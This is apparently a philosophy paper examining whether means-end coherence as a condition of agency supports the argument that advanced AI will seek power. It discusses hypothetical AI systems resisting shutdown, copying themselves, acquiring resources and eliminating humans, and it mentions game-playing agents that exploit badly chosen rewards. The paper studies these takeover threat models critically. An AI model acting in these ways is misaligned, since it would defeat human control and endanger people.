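# Does means-end coherence as a condition of agency support the argument that advanced AI is dangerous?

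## The risk argument and its assumption that AI systems will be coherent

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to the permanent loss of human control over the future, because capable systems might pursue goals that nobody intended and gather power to achieve them. Their argument treats such systems as agents, meaning things that have goals and beliefs and act in whatever ways they believe will best achieve those goals. In the philosophy of action, constitutivists hold that certain standards apply to anything that is an agent, simply because it is one. The most modest version of their view is that something counts as an agent only if it generally takes the means to its ends, whatever those ends are. If that is right, people who fear artificial agents may need no separate reason to expect them to pursue their goals coherently. But "coherence"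 may mean something much more demanding in the literature on AI risk than in the philosophy of action, in which case the philosophy would give the risk argument little support.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the risk argument its standard foundations by defending two theses about the motives of artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with each point on the graph representing a possible agent. An extremely intelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only about making as many paperclips as possible.

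The thesis is less bold than it sounds, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who has normal concern for his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be an excellent planner. The thesis is likewise compatible with moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, as long as a system could plan well without that understanding. Bostrom also allows for small exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

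The instrumental convergence thesis is about intermediate goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Bostrom claims that some of these would help with a very wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists survival, the preservation of one's present final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal lies in the future will usually achieve more if it still exists then and still has the goal, so it has a reason to prevent its own destruction and any tampering with its goals, even if it places no value on its own existence.

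The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already reached a similar conclusion in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot will resist being unplugged, because it can't play chess when it is switched off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources, although nobody gave it a wish to live or to own anything. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but finds the word "drive" misleading, because people do not normally have a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one serves a great many human goals.

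Together the theses give reason to doubt that a very intelligent machine would come to have good goals, or that a machine with a trivial goal would leave people alone. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. Human beings are a physical resource and might also be a threat. The system might cooperate with people for as long as that produced more decimals, then destroy them once it expected their destruction to produce more.

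Getting from there to a real prospect of catastrophe takes further steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six claims about the period up to 2070:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI systems.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Building systems with the right objectives will be much harder than building systems with faulty ones that still look attractive to deploy.
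- Some of the faulty systems will seek power over people.
- The problem will grow until humanity has lost power altogether.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Orthogonality matters to the argument because it is hard to give a system the right objectives. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that developers who have trained a superb planner cannot infer from its ability that it shares their goals or has any aversion to power. If most goals make power useful, and if it is hard to give a system the intended goals, developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that a new system will not seek power. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because giving systems the right goals may not be so hard.

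### Expected utility

Writers in this field usually model an advanced AI system as an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent chooses as if it gave each possible outcome a number, its utility, and took the option with the highest probability-weighted sum. For an act *a*, the sum is

EU(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, P(*s*) is the probability the agent assigns to a state, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *a* in that state.

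Suppose a delivery robot can go through a park or by the road. If it goes through the park, the parcel arrives on time if the park gate is open (utility 10), but the delivery fails if the gate is shut (utility 0). If it takes the road, the parcel always arrives, but late (utility 7). When the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the gate being open, the park route has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot goes through the park. At a probability of 0.6, the park route's expected utility is 6, so the robot takes the road. The two routes tie at 0.7.

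A robot could store probabilities and utilities and multiply them. Another robot could behave as if it maximised expected utility without calculating it. It would have only habits from training, with nothing that corresponds to a probability or a utility, yet it would still go through the park whenever the gate is more than 70 per cent likely to be open and take the road whenever it is less. The risk argument needs only the behaviour, since the danger lies in what systems do, but the behaviour must hold across many choices. Almost any single choice fits some set of utilities, so we can predict the next choice only if the same set fits both. People in this debate fear a coherent optimiser, a system that steers towards one stable set of final goals across situations and over time.

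An expected-utility maximiser can also seek more and more resources for a modest goal. In a footnote Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. A person with that goal would make them, perhaps count them again, and stop. A maximiser would still not be quite certain that it had made 32 paperclips of the right specification, and each further test would slightly raise the probability that it had. Unless some other action had a higher expected utility, it would keep testing and acquiring resources for the tests.

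### The argument in five premises

Constitutivism is the view that some norms apply to agents simply because they are agents. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, explains it using chess. Someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but doesn't try to achieve checkmate is not really playing chess, and because players have that aim, their moves can be judged by it. Players can still blunder or pass up a quick win to prolong the game, but according to *Constitutivism and Inescapable Agency* (2009), a person who systematically fails to abide by the standards of chess is not a chess player. A constitutive norm must in some way govern a thing for it to be a thing of its kind. Constitutivists disagree about which norms govern agents. Christine Korsgaard argues for Kant's Categorical Imperative, which would make a good deal of morality binding on agents. Minimal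 constitutivism is much less demanding. On this view, being an agent involves means-end coherence (the requirement not to intend an end, believe some act necessary for it, and yet fail to intend that act) and consistency of intentions (the requirement not to hold intentions that one believes one cannot carry out together), but no particular ends. Sharon Street holds a similar view about valuing rather than intending, on which valuing an end is in part valuing what one is fully aware is the necessary means.

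Minimal constitutivism and the literature on AI risk both leave the ends open, and that makes it tempting to join them:

1. Agents are by and large means-end coherent.
2. The AI systems that cause concern will be agents.
3. So those systems will by and large be means-end coherent, whatever their ends.
4. Means-end coherent systems behave like expected-utility maximisers.
5. Expected-utility maximisers with most final goals seek power and resist shutdown.

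If these five premises are true, the AI systems that cause concern will seek power and resist shutdown given most final goals. The argument is reconstructed from separate literatures, and none of the works discussed here defends all five. It also assumes the orthogonality thesis. If great intelligence ruled out all but benevolent goals, it would hardly matter how a system would act under most possible goals.

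Minimal constitutivists defend premise (1), and some theories of artificial agency also support it. Shea's *Representation and Agency* describes instrumentalist approaches, many of them inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system represents goals and means to them if its behaviour shows the right sort of pattern. These representations must then cohere to some extent. Other approaches require real internal representations. The instrumentalist reading makes the step to (3) very safe, but nobody could then establish that an AI system is an agent without first finding a good deal of coherence in its behaviour. Premise (2) would therefore already contain most of what (3) seems to add.

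On premise (2), Tarsney thinks it far from obvious that a highly capable system has to be an agent, but he expects people to build agents anyway because they are useful. He thinks that a language model on its own is not particularly agentic, but that developers can embed it in a larger system that takes an objective from a user, makes a plan, carries it out and revises it as results come in. Such a system can replace human labour. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives a related reason for building agents. People often cannot specify in advance every sub-goal that a task will require, so they give the system an end and some constraints and leave it to find the means. This is decent evidence that people will build artificial agents of some kind, but weaker evidence that those agents will have final goals of their own that last beyond the task.

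The argument depends mostly on (4) and (5). Omohundro defended (4) with a theorem from economics that goes back to John von Neumann. In his talk, he said that an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is exploitable, meaning that it is liable to lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. A system able to redesign itself would have an incentive to remove such weaknesses, and in the limit would behave as a rational economic agent. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an artificial intelligence should care that a formalism is popular among academics, and answers that an agent whose decisions are coherent will behave as if it had consistent utilities.

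Others are less convinced. *AI prediction case study 5* argues that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become a maximiser, and that real agents can only approximate the ideal. Tarsney uses expected-utility maximisation in his formal work, but calls it a substantive assumption and doubts that the threat of sure losses can justify it. Even Bostrom says that an agent who never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and may save effort.

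A more basic difficulty is that means-end coherence is a much weaker requirement than expected-utility maximization. The delivery robot is means-end coherent if, intending to deliver the parcel and believing that it must leave the depot to do so, it intends to leave the depot. This requirement doesn't determine whether a 65 per cent chance of an open gate is good enough to justify going through the park. Nor does it require the paperclip maker, once it believes it has its 32 paperclips, to count them again. Expected-utility theory settles both matters, but it relies on further axioms about preference.

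In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) states premise (5) directly, arguing that most goals require resources and more resources usually allow better outcomes, so a system that maximises expected utility will develop subgoals of acquiring them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates a claim about what would help an agent with a claim about what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A catastrophe further requires that agents pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the normal case, but Thorstad argues that the leading proofs do not establish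 anything so strong.

Thorstad's comparison with people also bears on minimal constitutivism. People are agents and generally take the means to their ends, but very few of them try to take over the world. He doubts that this is only because they expect to fail; most people find the prospect unappealing. So means-end coherence alone cannot be enough to make an agent want to disempower everyone else, and a defender of the argument has to find the danger in what (4) and (5) add, namely maximising and the range of goals that an artificial agent might have.

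## Why means-end coherence might be part of being an agent

Premise (1) of the reconstructed argument, that agents are by and large means-end coherent, has three main defences in the philosophy of action. One starts from what it is to will something, another from what it is to act intentionally, and the third from what it takes to interpret a being as having ends. Means-end coherence requires less than the name suggests, which affects how much any of them can support the risk argument.

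### What the two requirements rule out

Philosophers treat means-end incoherence as one case of a wider kind of irrationality, in which a person's mental states do not fit together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. In means-end incoherence the clash is between a belief and a person's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) breaks it into three parts. At a given time, a person

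- intends to do E,
- believes that she will do E only if she intends, at that time, to do M, and
- does not intend to do M.

Suppose Maya intends to go to Lisbon next month. Her passport has expired, and she believes she will get there only if she decides today to renew it. If she doesn't intend to renew it, she is means-end incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes three ways to resolve the incoherence. Maya could decide to renew the passport, give up the trip, or stop believing that she has to renew it today, perhaps because she learns that an identity card is enough.

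An agent can satisfy the requirement equally well in any of these three ways, and many philosophers word it to allow all three. If it specifically required intending the means, a tyrant who intends to stay in power, and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, would be required to intend the killing. As it is, he can become coherent by dropping his intention to stay in power. So means-end coherence does not make an agent persistent, since an agent can satisfy the requirement by dropping its ends at the first obstacle.

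The belief is worded narrowly because looser versions have counterexamples, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there need not intend to fly, because she may prefer to go by sea. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth knows that she will have to cause pain, but she need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she does. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, provided she trusts herself to form that intention when the time comes. Joseph Raz notes that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may therefore be very rare. Maya would be coherent if she believed, however foolishly, that the passport could wait until next week.

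The definition also uses outright belief rather than degrees of confidence. Suppose a man believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do, but sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Philosophers disagree about whether he can rationally intend to arrive on time or can only have it as a goal. An expected-utility maximiser would weigh the chances, so its standard differs from means-end coherence even in this ordinary case.

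The other requirement, consistency of intentions, rules out plans that the planner believes can't all be carried out. Suppose Maya also intends to be at her brother's wedding in Leeds on a day when she intends to be in Lisbon, and knows that she can't do both. There is nothing wrong with wanting both, but intending both is a mistake because she is then planning to do something she believes is impossible. She can make this mistake without being means-end incoherent. If she renews her passport for Lisbon and buys a suit for the wedding, she is taking the means to each end, but her intentions still conflict.

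### The Kantian route

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant claims that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in his power. He calls the claim analytic, meaning that it follows from the concept of willing an end. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, defends a version of this thought, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, which is more than wanting it.
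2. Means are the causes that an agent has available for bringing an end about.
3. So to will an end is to set oneself to use means to it.
4. Agents are beings that will ends.
5. So agents, simply as agents, are committed to taking the means to their ends.

The case for treating means-end coherence as part of agency rests mostly on the distinction between willing an end and wanting it. Maya might want to be in Lisbon, enjoy imagining it and envy friends who go, yet never do anything about it. She is not incoherent, because she has not set herself to get there. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, likewise denies that there is any genuine requirement to take the means to ends that one merely happens to desire. A person can, however, will an end before she knows of any means to it. Korsgaard describes such a person as resolved to do whatever she legitimately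 can, if only she knew what.

If the connection between ends and means were strictly analytic, nobody could will an end and fail to will the means, and a requirement that nobody can break is hardly a requirement. Korsgaard answers that taking the means is a constitutive standard of willing, and that an attempt at willing can fall short of it. The Kantian argument therefore leads to a claim about what agents are committed to, and leaves open how often they live up to that commitment.

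### The Anscombean route

G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with actions rather than the will. On her view an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which we ask for someone's reason. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. He is doing it to work a pump, he is working the pump to fill the water tank of a house, and he is filling the tank to poison the people inside. There is only one man moving one arm, but his answers arrange what he is doing in an order, with each step serving the next. We can set the argument out like this:

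1. To do something intentionally is to do something to which the question "Why?" applies.
2. The answer typically relates what the agent is doing, as a means, to some further thing that he is doing or aims to do.
3. So intentional action typically has a means-end structure.
4. Agents are beings that act intentionally.
5. So agents typically do things as means to their ends.

The word "typically" is there because Anscombe accepts "for no particular reason" as an answer. People can hum or doodle intentionally without any further purpose, but it is hard to imagine an agent that did nothing else.

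Some of Anscombe's followers have tried to derive a stricter norm from this structure. A man who buys timber and reads about sheds, with no thought of whether a shed will ever stand in his garden, is not building a shed. If he is building one, he is engaged in a process that ends with a finished shed, and omitting a necessary step is a fault in the process itself. The account works less well for ends that nobody finishes. A woman who cycles for her health does not reach a point at which her health is complete and she can stop. One reply is that her health is a general value that each ride expresses, and that the means-end structure belongs to the ride. Several of the goals that writers on AI risk imagine, such as calculating the decimals of pi, also cannot be finished.

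This argument gives much less support to consistency of intentions, because it applies to actions one at a time. The man at the pump could poison the household in the morning and set out with an antidote in the afternoon, and each action would have a good means-end structure.

### The interpretive route

Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis took up the position of someone who is trying to work out what another being believes and wants. Their views differ, but they support an argument of this form:

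1. A being has ends and beliefs only if we can make good sense of its behaviour by ascribing them to it.
2. The ascriptions make good sense of its behaviour only if it mostly does what would serve those ends if those beliefs were true.
3. Agents have ends and beliefs.
4. So agents mostly do what they believe will serve their ends.

Suppose Maya says every month for ten years that she is going to Lisbon, but never renews her passport or looks up a flight. Her friends would call her disorganised for the first few months, but after ten years they would conclude that she did not intend to go.

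Davidson held that an interpreter must find a person's thought and behaviour largely rational and consistent, since otherwise there would be nothing to identify as that person's beliefs and desires. People can act irrationally at times, but only if most of what they think and do makes sense. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis similarly required that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to someone should give him good reasons for what he does. Dennett's usual example is a computer that plays chess. The easiest way to predict its next move is to suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what it ought to do. Dennett called this "the intentional stance", and thought that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the full sense. He applied this even to thermostats, whereas Davidson thought that only creatures with a language have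 beliefs, so this approach alone doesn't settle which machines are agents.

Philosophers who think that having a goal requires an internal representation of it will reject (1). Another worry is that an unconstrained interpreter can find ends to suit almost any behaviour. For example, a man who never leaves his sofa could be interpreted as perfectly pursuing the end of staying on it. To guard against this, Davidson and Lewis say that, among the beliefs and desires that fit the behaviour, the interpreter should prefer those that would be reasonable for someone in the same position.

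Of the three routes, the interpretive one comes closest to supporting the risk argument, because its conclusion is about how agents mostly behave. It also supports consistency of intentions, since friends who think Maya intends both the wedding and the trip can't predict where she will be. But like other instrumentalist theories of agency, it makes coherence a test for having ends, so calling a system an agent would add little to what we had already observed.

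### Minimal and ambitious constitutivism

The norms that constitutivists have in mind are what Lavin (2017), in *Forms of Rational Agency*, calls internal standards, which apply to a thing because of what it is. The standards of health that a vet uses are internal to dogs in this sense, unlike the breed standards at a dog show. Minimal and ambitious constitutivists disagree about how much is internal to agency, and in particular about whether morality is.

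Korsgaard is the leading ambitious constitutivist. She argues that the Categorical Imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we can will as universal laws, has the same source as the requirement to take the means to our ends. On her account, willing is a way of being a cause, and causes operate according to laws. A will that regards itself as free cannot accept a law from outside itself, so its only law is to act on principles that have the form of a law. She concludes that both requirements are constitutive of action. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, had already argued that practical reason cannot require us to take means unless it also requires us to have certain ends. According to another abstract of the paper, the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone". If that is correct, minimal constitutivism is unstable, because anyone who accepts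 its one modest norm has to accept more demanding ones.

James Dreier's *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997) is a good example of the minimal view. Lavin groups Dreier with Sharon Street and Candace Vogler, and puts Korsgaard in a separate group with Sebastian Rödl, Michael Smith and David Velleman. For Dreier, to be an agent is to be disposed to deliberate by a rule of taking the acknowledged means to what one desires. This rule is a little broader than means-end coherence as defined above, because it starts from desires.

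Dreier's argument adapts a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in detail. In the dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding premises, but they are no use to someone who won't infer anything from them.

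Suppose Maya has the end of going to Lisbon and believes she must renew her passport to get there, but never applies means-end reasoning to her ends. We might try to help by giving her the further end of doing whatever instrumental rationality requires. She adopts it and sees that it too requires her to renew the passport, but she does nothing, because she does not apply means-end reasoning to this end either. Dreier concludes that instrumental rationality has a special status. He thinks moral ends lack this status, because a person can deliberate about what to do without having them.

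A sceptic can reply that instrumental rationality need not be an end. She could regard it as a capacity she has, and ask why she should exercise it. That seems a fair question, and it may show that Dreier has not established the authority of the means-end rule. It does much less to show that something could be an agent without the capacity. This distinction between the rule's authority and what agency requires also helps the minimal view against Korsgaard's charge of instability. Korsgaard's argument concerns what could make it true that anyone ought to take the means to their ends. One might agree with her that nobody is genuinely required to take the means to a worthless end, and still think that a being that never took the means to anything would not be pursuing ends.

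### Doubts about instrumental rationality

Raz went further and called instrumental rationality a myth. He accepted that reasons for an end carry over to the means. If I have an undefeated reason to do something, he thought, I also have reason to follow one of the plans that would facilitate it. But he denied that coherence as such adds a further reason. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a person who fails to take the means to her ends shows that she is not functioning well as an agent, but she need not have any reason to be coherent on that occasion. For example, a man who cannot shake off the intention to kill his boss has no reason to go about it efficiently.

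Niko Kolodny offers a different explanation of why incoherence seems wrong. When we tell someone that rationality requires her to change her mind, he suggests, we are pointing out what she already believes she has reason to do. The requirement feels authoritative to her because she has that belief, even though it may be false. Kolodny has also explored the idea that an incoherent person always has an attitude she ought to drop or lacks one she ought to have, so that incoherence is only a sign of the real mistake. That explanation has difficulty with optional ends. If two cans of beans are equally good, it is not true that I ought to intend to take the left one, or that I ought not to.

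These arguments matter a great deal to philosophers who hope to find the source of reasons in the nature of agency, but less to the risk argument, which depends on whether agents take the means to their ends, not on whether they have good reason to. Raz's view even fits the risk argument, since he regards means-end coherence as part of functioning well as an agent.

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, has a more radical doubt. Sylvan accepts that practical thought has an order of its own, beyond the agent's apparent reasons for particular acts, but denies that it is the order Anscombe called "calculative". Suppose I intend to respect your privacy, and so decide to knock and wait for an answer before entering your room. Knocking is what respecting your privacy amounts to here, and it would be odd to say that I chose it as a means to a state of affairs called "respect for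 your privacy". Similarly, someone who wants a light vegetarian lunch and sees a salad she likes the look of may order it for its own sake. Sylvan reserves the word "instrumental" for reasoning about how to promote an end, and argues that much of what passes for such reasoning is really acting for the sake of something one values.

Sylvan uses "means" in a strict, everyday sense that excludes preconditions (going to the park is not a means of flying a kite there) and acts that make up the end. The definition of means-end coherence used here is wider. If I intend to respect your privacy, believe that I will do so only if I intend to knock, and don't intend to knock, I am incoherent whether or not knocking counts as a means. Sylvan's cases therefore leave minimal constitutivism mostly unharmed, but they make it harder to use in the risk argument. An agent can be fully means-end coherent while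 treating some values as things to respect, so that it would not break into one room to protect the privacy of five others. The risk argument needs agents that treat their goals as outcomes to produce, preferably in large quantities, and means-end coherence does not require agents to treat their goals that way.

### Orthogonality and two notions of intelligence

Minimal constitutivism is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because it puts almost no limit on what an agent's ends can be. Means-end coherence is a relation between an end and the means to it. If Maya's end were to count the grains of sand on Boracay instead of to take her trip, the requirement would apply in the same way, but to different means. Consistency of intentions excludes only combinations of ends. A few peculiar ends are exceptions, such as never taking the means to any end, but they are as marginal as the exceptions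 that Bostrom already allows. This compatibility is not evidence for orthogonality, since the two requirements do not specify how intelligence and goals are related.

One of Bostrom's qualifications comes close to minimal constitutivism. He writes that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, the set may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes". Suppose an engineer stores the sentence "make paperclips" in a robot's memory, but no part of the robot's planning uses it. The robot does not have the goal of making paperclips. If a system has a goal only when that goal shapes its decisions, then any system with a final goal will take at least some of the means to it. Bostrom raises the point only because integration requires processing power, and perhaps intelligence, which would limit the goals very simple systems could have. But the requirement suggests that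 his thesis was already about somewhat coherent systems, in which case minimal constitutivism adds little to it. He does not assume complete coherence, since he says that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain".

In their original forms, two of the three routes restrict ends a little. Anscombe thought that if a man says he wants a saucer of mud, and can't say what is desirable about it, we do not understand him. Lewis thought that we should presume people to desire roughly what we think they ought to desire. A machine that wanted only paperclips would not easily meet either condition, but I doubt that either offers much protection. Anscombe let many things count as desirable in some respect, and if a machine kept making paperclips and found a way round every obstacle, even a charitable interpreter would have to credit it with that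 goal.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a more serious difficulty. They reconstruct the case for existential risk as an argument from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals (orthogonality). They think each premise is true in some sense of "intelligence", but not in the same sense. The claim about losing control is plausible if intelligence means general intelligence like ours, only much more of it. Orthogonality is plausible if intelligence is only skill at finding the means to a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the argument is invalid, and if it stays the same, they argue, one of the premises is false.

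Müller and Cannon's example is an enormously improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Existing programs like it are superhuman at their games but threaten nobody, because they cannot consider anything outside the game. To be dangerous, the improved program would have to be able to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think about such things outside the game would be unable to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. People reconsider and revise their goals, and a system that exceeds us in almost every domain should be able to do so too.

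Means-end coherence does not answer their question, because a system would be coherent whether it reflected on its goal and gave it up or never reflected at all. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers the question by separating ability from motive. Orthogonality is a claim about intelligence and final goals, so it allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning and write excellent papers on ethics. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, however, it has no motive to act on its moral conclusions. It could reconsider the goal, but changing it would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

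I think Dung is right that being able to reflect on a goal does not guarantee changing it. But the reply relies on the principle that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the superintelligence already has. This is much stronger than minimal constitutivism, on which agents take the means to their ends but may acquire new ends in other ways. People seem to acquire new ends, and one of Dung's explanations is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. That is not very convincing, given that some people starve themselves for a cause. Bostrom's fallback argument, which doesn't need the principle, is that even if beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, a sufficiently strong standing desire could override them.

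Dung also considers Olle Häggström's argument from metaethics. If there are moral truths, if a superintelligence would know them, and if anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The first and third assumptions have substantial support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation. But the link is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a professor of ethics is entirely unmoved by morality, defenders of the link say that she isn't really making moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but the machine would be no less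 dangerous. Nor would it be less dangerous if an ambitious constitutivist refused to call it an agent.

Dung thinks that refuting orthogonality would require showing that a system needs particular final goals to have or acquire certain abilities. Current practice in reinforcement learning gives some evidence against such a need, because developers can train systems to become very good at maximising almost any reward function they specify, including badly chosen ones. For example, some programs that play video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung admits that it is an open question whether developers could train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence with an equally wide variety of rewards. It is also uncertain whether a reward function is a system's final goal in the relevant sense.

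Müller and Cannon do not show that a system reflecting on its goals would end up with safe ones. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, although they do not endorse that conclusion. They also accept that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

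## What a constitutive norm does and does not predict

"Agents are by and large means-end coherent" could be a generalisation about how agents behave or a standard for assessing them. Similarly, someone who says that doctors keep their patients' secrets may know that some doctors gossip, and mean that those who do are doing their job badly. Constitutivists often want both readings. As Katsafanas explains the view, the same feature makes an event an action and gives us a standard for assessing it. The risk argument depends on the generalisation, which could be false even if the standard holds.

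### The problem of error

It must be possible to break a norm. Fix, in *The Error Condition*, compares traffic law with the law of gravity. If a piece of fruit fell faster than a formula for gravity allows, the formula would be false, but someone who drives down Route 66 on the left breaks American traffic law without invalidating it.

Constitutivists have trouble explaining how an agent can fail to take the means to its ends. If taking the means is part of what makes something an agent, then whatever fails to take them seems not to be an agent, so no agent has made a mistake. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, describes the worry that agents could exist only as perfect agents, so we could never criticise one for falling short. Some philosophers regard this as the main problem for constitutivism about rationality. Swanepoel (2019), in *What it Takes to Successfully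 Ground Rationality Norms in a Constitutive Account*, treats allowing for violations as one of the tests that any such account has to pass.

People do seem to be means-end incoherent sometimes. Suppose a man with a bad tooth intends to keep it, and believes he will keep it only if he decides this morning to ring the dentist. He is frightened of dentists, so he puts the matter out of his mind and goes to work. He is incoherent because he still intends to keep the tooth and still believes that this requires deciding to ring, but he doesn't decide to.

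Fix argues that an agent who breaks the norm is exercising, badly, the same capacity that agents exercise in following it. A girl who adds 36 and 18 and gets 2 has exercised her capacity to add, but badly. The right answer is 54 because she was adding; if she had been dividing, it would have been 2. In the same way, nobody succeeds in acting without taking sufficient means to the end, so someone who neglects the means is acting badly. A natural alternative is that agents have a separate capacity for breaking the norm, but Douglas Lavin saw a difficulty with this, which Fix develops. If the capacity to violate a principle were as much a part of agency as the capacity to follow it, agency would favour neither, and constitutivists could no longer explain why agents are committed to following it.

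This is a plausible account of how an agent can fail, but it doesn't limit how often the agent fails. Fix allows that a capacity can be poorly developed, as when a child can do some sums but not others.

### Three readings

We can read the constitutive claim in at least three ways:

- **The law reading:** agents are never means-end incoherent.
- **The threshold reading:** agents are mostly coherent, and anything that fails too often is not an agent.
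- **The standard reading:** agents are answerable to the norm, however often they fail.

The law reading would be the most useful for forecasting. If we knew that a machine was an agent, that it had a certain end and that it believed a certain step necessary, we could be sure that it would intend the step unless it gave up the end or the belief. But it is hard to believe that the man with the tooth stopped being an agent that morning, since he caught his train and did a day's work. A defender of the law reading could say instead that he never intended to keep the tooth. But if every lapse proves that the end was missing, the law fits any behaviour, and we can't use it to forecast because we can't know what an agent intends until we have seen what it does.

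The law reading also makes error impossible. Fix describes a lenient version of the condition that a norm must be possible to violate. On this version, which Lavin prefers, a principle can be a norm for an agent that never breaks it, provided that some possible agent could. A flawless machine might then be subject to the norm without ever being at risk of violating it. But the law reading fails even this version, because it implies that no possible agent is ever incoherent.

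On the threshold reading, people are agents, and so is the man with the tooth. Ferrero seems to have something like this reading in mind when he writes that systematic failure to be guided by the requirements of agency amounts to losing agency, while accepting that some agents are weak-willed and irresolute. Premise (1) of the risk argument is also worded this way, with the qualifier "by and large".

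How much the threshold reading predicts depends on where the threshold is. Suppose a plan has 50 necessary steps, a single missed step ruins it, and lapses are independent. An agent that takes each step 95 per cent of the time will complete the plan about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). At 99 per cent reliability the figure is about 60 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 95 per cent. Real agents often notice a lapse and go back, so these figures are too low, but an agent that is coherent "by and large" might still be very bad at long plans or very good at them. An overall rate also doesn't show where the failures will fall, since a woman may take the means to hundreds of small ends every day and never do anything about her pension.

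The standard reading allows for even the most disorganised people and fits best with the idea that means-end coherence is a norm, but it predicts very little. Perhaps being answerable to the norm involves some tendency to correct lapses one notices. Even so, the man could correct his by resigning himself to losing the tooth.

Fix, in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, takes a similar approach to two other claims about human action, that we act in pursuit of what seems good to us and that we know what we are doing. He thinks apparent counterexamples are possible but odd. Odd cases need not be rare, however. Dogs have four legs and a dog with three is missing one, and both claims would still be true if an epidemic left most dogs with three.

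A defender of the standard reading must also explain why the norm applies to some things and not others. A stone never takes the means to any end, but that doesn't make it an extremely incompetent agent. Fix can say that the stone has no capacity to act, but in his terminology only organisms have capacities. If we took that literally, no AI system built from computer hardware could be an agent in his sense. Premise (2), that the worrying systems will be agents, would then be false, but the machines would be no less dangerous.

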